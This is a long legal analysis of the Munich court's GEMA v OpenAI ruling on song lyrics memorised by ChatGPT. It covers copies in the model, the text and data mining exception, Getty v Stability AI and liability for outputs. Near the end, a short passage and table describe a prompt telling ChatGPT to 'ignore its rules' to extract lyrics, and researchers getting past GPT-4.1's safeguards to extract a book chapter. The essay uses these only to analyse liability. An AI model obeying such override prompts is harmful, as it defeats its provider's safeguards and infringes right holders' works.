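If the model gives each correct token in the hypothetical 100-token verse a probability of 99%, it lacks about 1.5 bits of the information needed to reproduce the verse, little more than the answer to one yes-or-no question. At 90% per token, it lacks about 15 bits. For a verse the model has never seen, where the correct token might have a probability of one in eight on average, it lacks 300 bits. The user would then have to supply the words, and OpenAI's description of the prompt as decisive would be fair.

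GEMA's questions contained little more than the song titles, so most of the information in the fairly long passages that the model reproduced correctly must have been in its parameters.

This doesn't settle the legal question, because a court could still require data that one can point to. But Article 2 contains no such condition, and adding one would have the odd result of letting a developer escape the reproduction right by storing works in a sufficiently tangled form. American law is similar on this point. It defines copies as objects from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", and Cooper and Grimmelmann conclude that, under US law, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised, though they take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases.

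### How far the compression comparison goes

The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files is good enough to support the court's main point, that data can be a copy of a work even if a person needs software to see or hear it. These files hold numbers, which software turns back into something close to the original. A small loss of quality does not stop the result from being a copy.

The comparison with an MP3 file fails in other respects. An MP3 file normally encodes one recording, and deleting the file removes only that recording. A model uses the same parameters for every text. OpenAI told the court that, given the current state of research, it cannot make a trained model unlearn a particular text.

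A better comparison might be an archive that compresses thousands of files together. The program stores later files partly as references to earlier ones, so removing the data for one file can damage others. The archive still clearly contains the files. But unlike a language model, it has an index and a fixed procedure for unpacking each file, so the comparison doesn't fully answer OpenAI.

A model also loses information differently from an MP3 encoder. The encoder removes a little from every second of a song, but a listener still hears the whole of it. A model may keep one passage exactly and lose the next entirely, as seems to have happened with "36 Grad".

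Size is a further argument against calling a whole model a compressed copy of its training data. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of about four bytes each, the training data took up 60 terabytes, more than 400 times as much. No known method can compress ordinary text that much and recover all of it, so most of the text must be gone, apart from what the model generalised from it.

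But the nine lyrics together would take up a few tens of kilobytes at most, so a model too small to hold a copy of its whole dataset could still hold copies of some well-known songs that appear on many websites. The court did not claim that a model is a compressed copy of its whole dataset, and the comparison with compression is only safe when applied to particular texts like these.

### When a text comes out only in part

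Article 2 covers reproduction "in whole or in part", so a model doesn't need to contain a complete lyric for there to be a copy. The EU Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an extract of eleven words can be a partial reproduction if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. Protection can cover the selection and arrangement of words, but never single words.

It follows that a model that outputs the first verse and chorus of "Über den Wolken" contains a copy of them, but the MP3 comparison can't show that it also contains the remaining verses.

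OpenAI would gain little for most of the songs by showing that some verses are missing. But the copy of "Männer" in the model may be no longer than the four correct lines, in which case GEMA's claim for that song can succeed only if those lines are protected by copyright on their own. OpenAI disputes that the lines from "Männer" and "36 Grad" are protected.

GEMA argued that a "certain probability" of making the work perceptible should be enough for a copy. The court required token sequences that are statistically probable, but it didn't say how probable. It also weakened this requirement by saying that difficulties and the need for special knowledge don't matter.

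The research on books shows why some limit is necessary. At the 0.1% probability threshold that Cooper and colleagues used for extraction, about ten bits of the passage are missing. A person could supply them in about a thousand tries, if they could recognise the right answer. Far lower probabilities were enough to tell a training passage from unseen text, but at those probabilities 70 to 90 bits are missing, and nobody could recover the passage without more or less knowing it already.

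A passage like that has left a trace in the parameters, but calling the trace a copy would make the word too broad. The "special knowledge" in the court's reasons should therefore mean knowledge of how to read the model, not knowledge of the text. The Higher Regional Court could adopt this reading without changing the result for songs that ChatGPT returned in response to plain questions.

### Reactions and the view from Luxembourg

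According to Conventus Law, the Regional Court has since applied the same reasoning to music in GEMA's case against Suno.

The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the point. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), delivered on 3 November, concerns *Like Company*, a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google and the first generative AI case to reach that court. The opinion treats training on protected works as involving reproduction, and discusses the finished model separately from the earlier stages. But Szpunar advises the court to declare the questions about training inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained its models on the publisher's articles. The judges may therefore decide the case without saying whether a model can be a copy.

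IE-Forum's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright* criticises Szpunar for comparing the use of a model to distributing a book in one country after someone copied it without permission in another. It argues that training produces an entirely different product, a model, which can't be distributed as a copy of the work. This is a fair objection to treating every model as a copy of everything in its training data. The objection is weaker for a model that has memorised a text, because a new product can still contain an old text, as an anthology contains poems.

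### Getty Images v Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London gave a judgment that many readers took to be the opposite of Munich's. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, alleging that the company used millions of pictures from Getty's website to train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text.

According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and about the generated images. That left secondary infringement, which in English law concerns dealing in illegal copies rather than making them.

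Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* sets out the rules in the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. Section 22 forbids importing an "article" that the importer knows or has reason to believe is an "infringing copy", and section 23 covers possessing and dealing in one. Under section 27(3), an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have been an infringement. This stops importers from avoiding British copyright by having the copying done abroad.

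Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because Stability had copied Getty's pictures to make it, which would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with several steps in this argument. According to Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she found evidence that Stability had trained on Getty's works, probably in the United States, and found that downloading the model in the UK amounted to importation. She would also have found that Stability knew or had reason to know that the model was an infringing copy, partly because its staff had discussed how often Getty's watermark appeared.

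The claim failed because Smith did not accept that the model was an infringing copy. In the passage that Wiggin (2025) reproduces, she says it isn't enough that copying took place while Stability was making the model. Training altered the weights, but the finished model did not store any of the works. The weights were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

Smith's view supports OpenAI's position, but Getty had not contested the point. Burges Salmon points out that Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion was itself a copy or stored copies of Getty's pictures, and Chambers considers it critical that Getty acknowledged that the weights do not store them. Smith therefore did not have to decide whether the model had memorised particular photographs.

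| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Main argument about the model | It contains the works | Making it involved copying the works |
| Legal rule | Right of reproduction | Ban on importing and dealing in infringing copies |
| Does the model store the works? | Disputed; the court inferred it from the outputs | Getty accepted that it does not |
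| Result | The models contain copies | The model is not an infringing copy |

The two results are compatible, since both courts could agree that a model can be a copy of a work if it has memorised the work, but not otherwise. Their reasoning is harder to reconcile. Smith treated learned patterns and stored copies as alternatives, while the Munich judges thought that a model can store a copy as patterns. If a British claimant proved that a model returns the claimant's text word for word, an English court would have to choose between these views, and Smith's ruling would not force it to take OpenAI's side.

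Smith herself gave Getty permission to appeal, on 16 December 2025 according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). She called this a question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ", as quoted in Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026 with Getty appeal*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) previewed the Court of Appeal hearing, and Hogan Lovells lists the appeal as pending.

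Getty's appeal is unlikely to bring the English and German courts into direct conflict. According to Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK*, Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not be an actual copy. If Getty wins, English law will be stricter than the Munich ruling, because importing a model could infringe copyright even if the model had memorised nothing. If Getty loses, the Court of Appeal will have confirmed that an infringing copy must contain a copy, and GEMA argues that OpenAI's models contain copies.

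## Whether the exception for text and data mining covers training

OpenAI argued that even if its models contained copies of the lyrics, the text and data mining exception allowed them. LG München I rejected this defence (paragraphs 191 to 211) but agreed with OpenAI that the exception applies to AI training in principle, which GEMA had questioned. The main dispute is whether it also covers copies that stay in the model after training.

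### The rule and its conditions

*Directive (EU) 2019/790* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 is for research organisations and for institutions such as public libraries and museums. Article 4 is open to everyone and allows mining for any purpose, including commercial purposes (Wolters Kluwer, *The New Copyright Directive*), but right holders can opt out of it. Margoni and Kretschmer (2021) describe this as a power to "contract-out".

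Article 4 of the directive covers copies of "lawfully accessible works" made "for the purposes of text and data mining". According to recital 18, one of the explanations at the start of the directive, these include works that are publicly available online.

Whoever does the mining may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Section 44b of the German Copyright Act, as translated in Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, requires them to delete the copies once they are no longer needed. The exception doesn't apply if the right holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". For works on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable.

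Right holders receive no payment for mining under either exception. When Germany adopted section 44b in 2021, right holders feared losing licence income. The government replied in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 19/27426*, the parliamentary paper containing the bill, that they could block mining with a reservation and then sell permission for it.

Article 4 does not limit the separate right to make a work available to the public, so even a complete win on the exception would not entitle OpenAI to offer the lyrics to ChatGPT's users.

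### What the court accepted

OpenAI cited a European Commission paper on artificial intelligence from April 2018, a year before the directive, to show that EU lawmakers knew developers used data to train models. The court agreed and added that the exception would apply even if lawmakers had not known, because recital 18 mentions the development of new applications and technologies and recital 3 calls for "future-proof" rules. The German government had also named machine learning in its explanation of section 44b. A summary of the reform by the Hochschule Kaiserslautern (2021), a university of applied sciences, likewise gave artificial intelligence as an example of what the new rule would allow.

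In the court's view, the exception does authors little harm because the copies needed for the analysis are only technical aids that nobody uses to enjoy the work. Examples are a text converted to a new file format or loaded into a computer's working memory.

Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *Klärung und Anpassung 44b UrhG* (2024), published in the German parliament's lobby register, calls section 44b a doubtful basis for the machine learning behind generative AI. If that were right, OpenAI would have needed permission even to collect the lyrics. But the court's view fits the definition of text and data mining better, because software that adjusts parameters to predict the next token is automatically analysing texts for patterns, whatever the developer later sells.

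The Hamburg Regional Court had already discussed the exception on 27 September 2024, in a case about LAION, an image dataset for training AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the Hamburg judges commented on section 44b at length but did not have to decide whether it applied. The case concerned the dataset, so it offers little guidance on copies in a finished model. The Munich judges drew on it mainly for its distinction between data preparation, training and use.

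This separation has led to some confusion about what the Munich court held. In paragraph 193, the judges excluded from the exception only the copies that end up in the model. Yet Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement Of Song Lyrics 'Memorised' By ChatGPT* (2025) concludes that the exception can justify creating the dataset but not training the model. A subtitle in Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) and an editor's headnote in the published ruling make a similar claim.

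The difference matters because training software has to load texts into memory to analyze them, and those copies disappear afterwards. The court listed storage in working memory among the permitted acts, but treated it as part of preparing the data. It would make little sense to allow a developer to assemble a dataset for analysis and then forbid the analysis because it requires loading the files.

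### Why the court excluded copies in the model

The judges distinguished between information about a text and the text itself. EU law defines mining as analysis "in order to generate information". The court said that for a language model, this information includes rules of syntax, common terms, relations of meaning, and features of expression such as word choice and repetition. A developer may transfer all of this into the model's parameters. A model can therefore learn from thousands of songs that German lyricists like to rhyme "Herz" (heart) with "Schmerz" (pain) without infringing anyone's rights.

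OpenAI could object that the definition also covers correlations, and that a memorised lyric is a set of correlations because the parameters only make each token likely to follow the ones before it. But correlations that together determine the wording of a song amount to that wording. If they counted as mere information, so would an ordinary text file, which also records which character follows which.

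The court reached the same result from the words "for the purposes of text and data mining", reasoning that a lyric that remains in the finished model serves no further analysis. OpenAI had also argued that any copies were unintended because it did not design its models to reproduce training texts. The court replied that, in that case, OpenAI had not made the copies for the purpose of mining. That does not necessarily follow, because people can make a copy by accident while pursuing a purpose that the law allows. The judges gave a stronger reason when they added that even deliberate copies of this kind would serve no analysis.

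The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, which requires an unintended gap in the law and interests similar to those in the cases lawmakers regulated. They were prepared to assume that lawmakers had overlooked memorisation. But they thought that lasting copies in a model harm the exploitation of a work in a way that preparatory copies do not, and that authors would receive nothing in return. Citing Sesing-Wagenpfeil (2024), they added that an analogy would make right holders bear the entire risk of memorisation, even though that risk comes solely from developers.

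One of their arguments is mistaken. They cited recital 17 to argue that the mining exceptions cause only "minimal" harm, but that assessment refers to the exception for scientific research, as Wolters Kluwer also notes. The recital does go on to rule out compensation under both exceptions. For commercial mining, however, lawmakers gave right holders an opt-out rather than predicting that the harm would be minimal.

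Recital 6 would have supported the court better, because it limits exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the right holder's legitimate interests. A lasting copy from which millions of users can retrieve a song's lyrics is hard to reconcile with those conditions.

### OpenAI's reading

OpenAI argued that lawmakers knew about AI training and wanted to allow it, so the exception must cover every copy that training produces. Otherwise, it said, the exception could not help people develop new technologies, as recital 18 describes. OpenAI also compared the analysis of texts in training to a person's enjoyment of a work, which requires no licence. It added that any copies in a model last only as long as the model is in operation.

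Parts of the directive support a broader view than that of the court, which described the permitted copies as purely preparatory. Recital 8 mentions copies that occur "in the process of text and data mining", for example when software converts data into a uniform format. Recital 18 refers to copies for "the technical process". A copy can therefore fall under the exception even if it is first made during training.

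The time limit is a bigger problem for OpenAI. People may keep copies only for as long as mining requires, so the exception must be meant for temporary copies that aid mining. OpenAI's answer would let them keep copies for as long as a product is on the market. By the time ChatGPT answered a question about "Bochum", the analysis of the song for patterns had already taken place in training.

The court agreed that analysing a text, like reading it, needs no licence. But GEMA's complaint is about copies of the lyrics kept in the model, so the comparison with reading also fails to address it. Being free to read a library book does not entitle someone to keep a photocopy of it.

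OpenAI's best argument is probably that some memorisation is unavoidable. If developers can't train a capable model without it, a permission to train is worth little unless it includes the resulting copies. But Article 4 covers copies that serve text and data mining, and a copy can be an unavoidable side effect of training without serving that purpose. OpenAI itself calls regurgitation a bug and tries to prevent it.

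The court's reading is the better one, but less obvious than the judges made it sound. In paragraph 208 they rejected OpenAI's view because of the exception's "clear wording" and, as Meese notes, saw no need for a preliminary reference on it. Yet in paragraph 233, in discussing whether OpenAI had been negligent, they accepted that no supreme court had settled the exception's scope and that no prevailing opinion had clearly formed.

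### If nobody can prevent memorisation

The court concluded in paragraph 209 that if memorisation is unavoidable, the exception does not cover training on protected works. The judges took this view from a legal commentary and did not explain what they meant by preventing memorisation.

A great deal depends on this, since researchers know of no complete way to stop models from repeating training texts. If one memorised work anywhere in the dataset is enough, practically every large model will fail the test. Suppose that a developer trains a model on a million works, and that each has a chance of only 1 in 100,000 of ending up in the model, independently of the others. The chance that the model memorises at least one is:

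1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

On this reading, paragraph 209 would negate much of what the court had just said, because allowing developers to prepare data for training is pointless if the training itself never qualifies for the exception. This reading would also make the lawfulness of copying an obscure poem depend on whether the model had memorised a famous song.

The paragraph makes more sense if courts apply it to each work separately. The exception would then fail only for works that the developer can't keep out of the parameters. This fits the research on books, which found that memorisation varies greatly between works.

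A developer has to copy a work before knowing whether the model will memorise it. Memorisation is predictable in some cases, though, such as well-known lyrics that appear on many websites. GEMA said OpenAI could remove duplicates effectively or buy licences.

The Higher Regional Court could uphold the result for the nine songs without adopting paragraph 209, and has good reason to leave that paragraph out. The Regional Court seems willing to restrict training itself. Its July 2026 order bars Suno from training on certain songs without permission, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

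### GEMA's reservation and robots.txt

The parties also argued at length about whether GEMA had validly opted out. Much of the argument concerned robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) which parts of the site not to visit. OpenAI said that it had respected these files when it built its datasets. It also relied heavily on data from Common Crawl, a large free collection of web pages, whose crawler is called CCBot.

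| Issue | GEMA | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Where the lyrics came from | Right holders had not agreed to free publication online, and most of the websites OpenAI named carried reservations | Right holders had agreed, and the source websites either had no robots.txt file or did not use it to block CCBot |
| GEMA's own reservation | It was valid, and GEMA had pointed it out to OpenAI's parent company | GEMA had no authority to declare it, added it to its website's legal notice only in 2024 and did not make it machine-readable |
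| robots.txt | It can block folders and addresses but not particular works, and it can't express licence terms | It is the recognised market standard |
| Proof | OpenAI must show for every source that no valid reservation existed | OpenAI has shown enough, and naming every source would be unreasonable |

GEMA added that an opt-out only helps right holders who know that someone plans to use their work. It said that developers do not tell them and that OpenAI treats its training data as a trade secret. OpenAI replied that a collecting society has to monitor its own licensees and should check for itself if it doubts that Common Crawl respects reservations. GEMA's 2023 terms for online music required licensees to declare a reservation.

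Recital 18 supports GEMA on the form of a reservation of rights. It lists the "terms and conditions of a website or a service" among machine-readable means, so robots.txt can't be the only valid method. It is less certain whether a sentence in a legal notice qualifies, because a language model can interpret it easily but a simple crawler checks for a standard signal in a standard place.

A bigger problem is that a website's operator controls its robots.txt file but may not own the copyright in what the site publishes. A songwriter can't edit the file for a fan's lyrics page. If the fan posted the lyrics without permission, the lack of a block is no evidence of what the songwriter wants, and Article 4 requires the reservation to come from the right holder. GEMA claims to represent the right holders, but a crawler on the fan's page would never have found its notice.

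Lyrics on unauthorised pages may also not be "lawfully accessible". Recital 18 includes works available to the public online but does not specify who must have put them there. If only works published with permission count, the exception would not cover copying from such pages, even if the rightholder had not reserved their rights.

The court did not have to resolve any of this, because a reservation only matters for copying that the exception would otherwise allow, and the judges had already decided that the exception does not allow copies in the model. The reservation might have mattered for OpenAI's dataset, but GEMA had not asked the court to rule on that. Since the reservation played no part in the court's reasoning, a songwriter who never opted out could rely on the same reasoning, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that near-verbatim outputs can undermine the exception "particularly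 where rightsholders have reserved rights".

If the Higher Regional Court decided that the exception does cover memorised texts, GEMA's reservation could determine whether it wins its claim about the models. The judges would need to know where and when OpenAI obtained each lyric, and a notice that GEMA posted in 2024 would not help it against copying that OpenAI had finished earlier.

### Research, incidental use and consent

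OpenAI also invoked section 60d, the German exception for research organisations, which has no opt-out. It argued that the whole group is a research organisation because its parent company was founded as a non-profit, has remained one and carries out scientific research. The court answered that an organisation with commercial aims must either reinvest all its profits in research or work under a state-recognised public-interest mission, and OpenAI had not claimed to do either.

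Recital 12 of the directive would have been another obstacle, because it excludes organisations that commercial companies control if this control could give those companies preferential access to the research results. Section 60d also covers only copying for text and data mining, so the court's objection to lasting copies would probably have applied to a genuine research institute too.

The defence of incidental use was weaker. Section 57 of the Copyright Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, allows people to copy works that are "incidental to the actual subject matter", typically something like a poster in the background of a film scene. OpenAI said the nine lyrics were negligible compared with its whole training dataset.

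The court rejected OpenAI's argument that the lyrics were negligible within the training dataset, because section 57 requires a main work and a dataset is not a work. This reading is stricter than the wording, which mentions only a subject matter. But the argument would have failed anyway, because any single text is negligible in a large enough dataset, and accepting it would let a developer make its copying lawful by copying more.

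OpenAI's last defence was that the right holders had consented by putting the lyrics online without protection. German courts recognise a simple form of consent, under which people who make a work freely accessible on the internet have to expect its customary uses. The Federal Court of Justice developed this rule in a case about thumbnails in search results. OpenAI claimed that training language models on collected web pages had been a customary use since 2018. GEMA replied that neither right holders nor the general public knew about such models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

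It was unclear whether the right holders had made the lyrics freely accessible, and the court said OpenAI had to prove that they had. The court left the point open because it did not think right holders had to expect training. They had even less reason to expect a model to contain lasting copies, which OpenAI itself regarded as a fault. The judges also thought that implied consent would undermine section 44b. Lawmakers had allowed copying only for mining, and OpenAI was asking the court to infer a broader permission merely from a text being online.

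This part of the ruling is convincing. A songwriter who published lyrics on a website in 2019 might have expected a search engine to show an extract with a link, but it is much harder to argue that they agreed to let a chatbot reproduce the lyrics without sending users to the website.

### Proposals for a paid exception

In paragraph 209, the court noted that lawyers are discussing a new exception that would permit training even if models memorise works, and would require payment to authors. The court cited a symposium on collective payment models due to take place in the week of the ruling, but pointed out that no such exception is in force.

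Netzwerk Autorenrechte is lobbying the German parliament to clarify section 44b and add a duty to pay. The network first registered this demand in March 2024, and the entry was still current in March 2026.

At present, songwriters can refuse permission for mining by reserving their rights, and can then negotiate a price, but they receive nothing if the reservation is missing or invalid. A paid exception would guarantee them some income but remove their power to refuse. OpenAI could keep memorised texts in its models without identifying them, though it would have to pay for them. GEMA's business is collecting such payments, but it could no longer threaten to seek a court order when it negotiates.

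Germany probably can't make this change alone. Article 4 sets the scope of the general mining exception for the whole EU, and GEMA argued on another point in the case that the 2001 directive contains an exhaustive list of the exceptions member states may adopt. A more likely route is the European Commission's evaluation of the 2019 directive, which could take place no earlier than 7 June 2026, according to the Deutscher Bundestag paper.

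## Who is responsible for lyrics in ChatGPT's answers

GEMA's second claim concerned the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. A company can infringe copyright by displaying a protected text even if its chatbot's model contains no copy in the legal sense, so GEMA could lose the first claim and still win this one. LG München I held that the answers reproduced the nine lyrics and made them available to the public, and that OpenAI was responsible for both.

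### How much the claim depends on memorisation

The claims about the model and its outputs are connected. Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that the court based its decision primarily on the copies in the model, and the judges returned to memorisation several times when they discussed the outputs.

OpenAI argued that its outputs were original works of a machine. Copyright doesn't stop two people from writing the same thing independently, which German lawyers call a double creation. OpenAI said that machine generation differs so much from human writing that the usual standards for double creations don't apply. GEMA replied that training on the lyrics fully explained the outputs. The court sided with GEMA because OpenAI had trained the models on the lyrics and, in the court's view, the models contained copies of them.

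Neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and that alone would have been enough to rule out the possibility that ChatGPT produced them independently. Similarly, a songwriter who had studied "Bochum" line by line could hardly claim to have come up with the same words independently, and nobody would need to decide whether the songwriter's memory was a copy.

In holding OpenAI responsible, the judges wrote that it gives the public access to lyrics memorised in its models, and that it controls the outputs partly because it is responsible for the memorisation. Förster (2026) summarises the ruling more strongly, saying that OpenAI has this control because it determines what the models memorise.

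All of this depends on the factual finding that the models return the lyrics because of their training, but not on the legal conclusion that the parameters are a reproduction. The court expressly said that OpenAI can make lyrics available without holding a physical copy ready for users, because the making-available right covers non-physical uses of a work.

If OpenAI wins on the model, the effect on the ruling about the outputs depends on why it wins. If the Higher Regional Court decides that the model's parameters are not a copy of the lyrics, it can uphold the ruling on the outputs with few changes. The same is true if it extends the text and data mining exception to copies in the model, since OpenAI did not explain how showing lyrics to users would serve text and data mining. A finding that GEMA's screenshots do not prove memorisation would be a greater risk to GEMA, but the screenshots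 would still show the lyrics, and OpenAI would have to explain how they got there.

According to IE-Forum, Google's lawyers told the EU Court of Justice at the hearing in *Like Company* that copying a book and distributing the copy are different acts, so courts must analyse them separately. That approach suited Google, but in Munich it would help GEMA keep its second claim if it lost the first.

### When a partial or altered lyric infringes

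OpenAI said that almost all the answers were hallucinations that kept a sufficient distance from the original lyrics. Under Section 23 of the German Copyright Act, an author's rights also cover altered versions of a work, unless the new version keeps a sufficient distance from the original.

The court asked whether original elements of the lyrics, meaning those that express the writer's free creative choices, remained recognisable in the answers. It did not compare the overall impression of the two texts, and cited Advocate General Szpunar's May 2025 opinion in another case, *Mio*. Under this test, four protected lines can still be recognisable when forty invented ones follow them, even if the whole text looks like a new song.

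The judges saw no need for a detailed analysis of the five songs that ChatGPT had returned in large part. For each of the other four, they found that the correct passage was protected on its own and that the made-up text around it did not obscure it.

The chorus of "36 Grad" has 25 words in four lines. The court pointed to its rhyming couplets, regular line length and repeated opening. It also said that the chorus treats great heat as part of a happy summer mood and turns a common saying about life into its opposite. One line works as both an order and a wish. The judges concluded that the writers had deliberately combined everyday language with a poetic point of view.

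OpenAI objected that GEMA's answer for this song came from two prompts, one for the chorus and one for the first verse, and that the court should judge each output separately. The court treated them as one. Separating them would have helped OpenAI little, and only with the made-up verse, because the chorus output, taken alone, was a word-for-word copy.

The passage from "Männer" is a harder case. It has 15 words in four lines, each starting with the song's title and continuing with something men do, give or need. The court praised the parallel structure, the almost slogan-like language and the tension between outward strength and inner fragility. In its view, the lines create a modern, ambivalent image of men that opposes stereotypes.

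Without the four repetitions of the title, 11 words remain. The extract in *Infopaq* was also 11 words long, but protection depends on the content, not on the word count. Many of the features that the Munich judges listed, such as repeated openings and simple language, are standard techniques in pop songs. The case for protection therefore rests on the particular choice and order of the statements about men. That case is reasonable, but the Higher Regional Court could accept the test and still disagree, and GEMA would then lose its claim for one of the nine songs.

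Fifteen words were very little evidence of what the model had memorised. They can still be enough for an output to infringe copyright, because the words are visible on the screen and nobody has to infer anything from them. The court only has to decide whether copyright protects them.

Hitz (2026), in *The Show is Over (for the Time Being)*, writes that operators are liable when a simple prompt produces full lyrics. The ruling goes much further. It is also stricter in tone than some American case law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) compares it with *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which an expert could not get any Llama model to produce more than 50 words and punctuation marks of the plaintiffs' books. The American judge inferred from this that users could not read the books through the model. But he was considering whether training harmed the market for the books, whereas the Munich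 judges had to decide whether particular answers infringed.

### Copies on devices and in the chat history

The court found two separate acts, the first of which was reproduction. When ChatGPT displays a lyric, the user's device holds it in working memory. For registered users, OpenAI also saves the conversation on its cloud servers so they can reopen it later.

The saved conversation is easier to attribute to OpenAI than the copy in working memory, because OpenAI runs the servers and designed the chat history, while the working-memory copy is on the user's own phone or computer. The judges treated the two alike because they thought OpenAI controlled the content in both cases. If the Higher Regional Court gave more weight to who owns the equipment, GEMA could still rely on the saved conversation.

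### Making the lyrics available

The second act was making the lyrics available to the public. Anyone with an internet connection can use ChatGPT at any time without registering, so the court readily found that there was a public and that people could choose when and where to get the lyrics. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) also argues that distributing AI outputs through public interfaces may fall under the right of communication to the public.

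The communication must also reach a "new" public, meaning people the right holder did not have in mind when first allowing publication, unless it uses a different technical means. The court thought it made no difference whether the lyrics were already online with permission. Putting a text from one website on another without permission reaches a new public, and the judges considered this even clearer for a language model. GEMA added that a chatbot replaces the source, whereas a search engine sends people to it.

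OpenAI's better objection was that it does not keep the lyrics ready for anyone, because ChatGPT generates each answer afresh and may get it wrong, unlike a website that shows every visitor the same text. The court replied that it is enough that people can call up a work, whether or not they do, and that the differences in the answers were too small to matter.

This is convincing for songs that ChatGPT returns regularly, but less so for a passage that appears only occasionally. If 10,000 people ask for a chorus and one in twenty receives it, about 500 people get it, and EU case law does count people who gain access one after another. Yet it would be odd to describe a text as available on demand when 95% of the people who ask for it get something else.

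Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company*, published a year after the Munich ruling, offers a way to deal with this. According to Закон і Бізнес's *Чатботи зі штучним інтелектом можуть порушувати права видавців преси* (2026), a Ukrainian legal news report, he thinks a chatbot provider will normally infringe the right if a publication's form of expression is systematically recognisable in answers to relevant questions. Applying this test to the Munich case would require evidence of how often ChatGPT returned each lyric. GEMA's further rounds of questions may provide enough.

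### Who makes the copy

OpenAI argued that only the user makes the copy, because the user determines the content with a prompt and starts an automatic process, using ChatGPT as a tool.

To decide who is responsible for a reproduction, the Federal Court of Justice looks for the person who technically brings about the physical copy. It applies criminal law rules on perpetrators and accomplices, under which the perpetrator is whoever controls the act. The Munich court held that this was OpenAI because it runs the models, selected the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and is responsible for their architecture. The models generated the specific content of the answers, and in the court's view a user who merely triggers the output with a prompt does not become the maker of the copy.

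The parties argued about which older service ChatGPT resembles. German courts treat users of an online radio recorder, who tell the service what to record, as the makers of the recordings. The Munich judges said OpenAI's models are not recording devices. Operators of sales platforms are not responsible for what sellers put in their offers, but the judges said OpenAI is different because it shapes the content of its models.

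A jukebox is perhaps a closer comparison. The customer chooses the song, but the owner filled the machine with records. OpenAI could object that it did not pick the nine songs and probably never looked at them, since they came from a huge collection of web pages. "Selected" only loosely describes what it did, but OpenAI still put the songs into its training data, much as a jukebox owner might load thousands of records without reading the labels.

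EU law governs who is responsible for making a work available, and the case law has dealt with hosting platforms and search engines. When a company only provides the infrastructure for someone else's communication, the EU Court of Justice holds it liable only if additional factors are present, in particular that it played a central role and acted deliberately. OpenAI wanted the Munich court to apply similar limits to general-purpose AI. The judges refused because these factors serve to extend liability to intermediaries, and in their view OpenAI had communicated the lyrics itself.

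That reply assumes part of what it should prove, since OpenAI's whole argument was that it only provides a tool. The judges therefore did well to add that OpenAI would be liable even if the extra factors applied. OpenAI played a central role, because without its training users could not get the lyrics with simple prompts. It had also known about memorisation since 2021 at the latest, and it runs the service for profit. GEMA also pointed to OpenAI's advertising slogan, "Get answers. Find inspiration.", which it said leads people to expect a knowledge database.

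### Where the user takes over

The court accepted that OpenAI might lose control of an output if the user provokes it, but did not define provocation. It stressed that GEMA's prompts were simple and open and did not dictate any content, and contrasted them with OpenAI's 13-part riddle.

| Prompt | What the user contributes | Who is probably responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the lyrics of "Bochum" | The title | OpenAI |
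| Pastes in the lyrics of "Bochum" and asks for a spelling check | The complete text | The user |
| Gives the first line of "Bochum", tells ChatGPT to ignore its rules and demands the rest word for word | One line, and an attempt to get round the safeguards | Unclear |

Asking ChatGPT to check the spelling of lyrics resembles photocopying, since the user supplies the lyrics and would get the same result from a model that had never been trained on the song. The "lyrics expert" instruction in GEMA's custom agents is much closer to a plain question asking for the lyrics, since it contains none of them.

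The court's criteria conflict when a prompt tells ChatGPT to ignore its rules. The user clearly provokes the output, but nearly all the words come from the model. The same was true when researchers got past GPT-4.1's safeguards and obtained the first chapter of a Harry Potter novel.

The source of the words seems a better test of whether OpenAI is responsible at all. Otherwise a provider could escape liability by adding a weak filter and blaming anyone who gets past it for provoking the output. The user's conduct should still count, both for the user's own liability and for deciding whether the provider has done enough. A company that blocks plain requests for lyrics has a much better defence when a determined attacker extracts them than one whose chatbot gives them to anyone who asks.

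### Criticism and a different test

Commentators have paid much more attention to the court's findings on copies in the model than to its findings on who is responsible for the outputs. Some simply report the latter. Thyagarajan, for example, writes in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user. The EU Court of Justice could develop a test for infringing outputs in *Like Company*, but the European Copyright Society has urged it to be cautious, partly because the facts are unclear.

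Szpunar's opinion offers the most serious alternative to the Munich court's approach. As Закон і Бізнес reports, he would hold a chatbot provider liable if the use is built into its business model or if it failed to take suitable measures to prevent it. The Munich court considered neither question before it classed OpenAI as a direct infringer. Under Szpunar's test, the case would depend partly on whether OpenAI's efforts to stop its models from repeating training texts were good enough.

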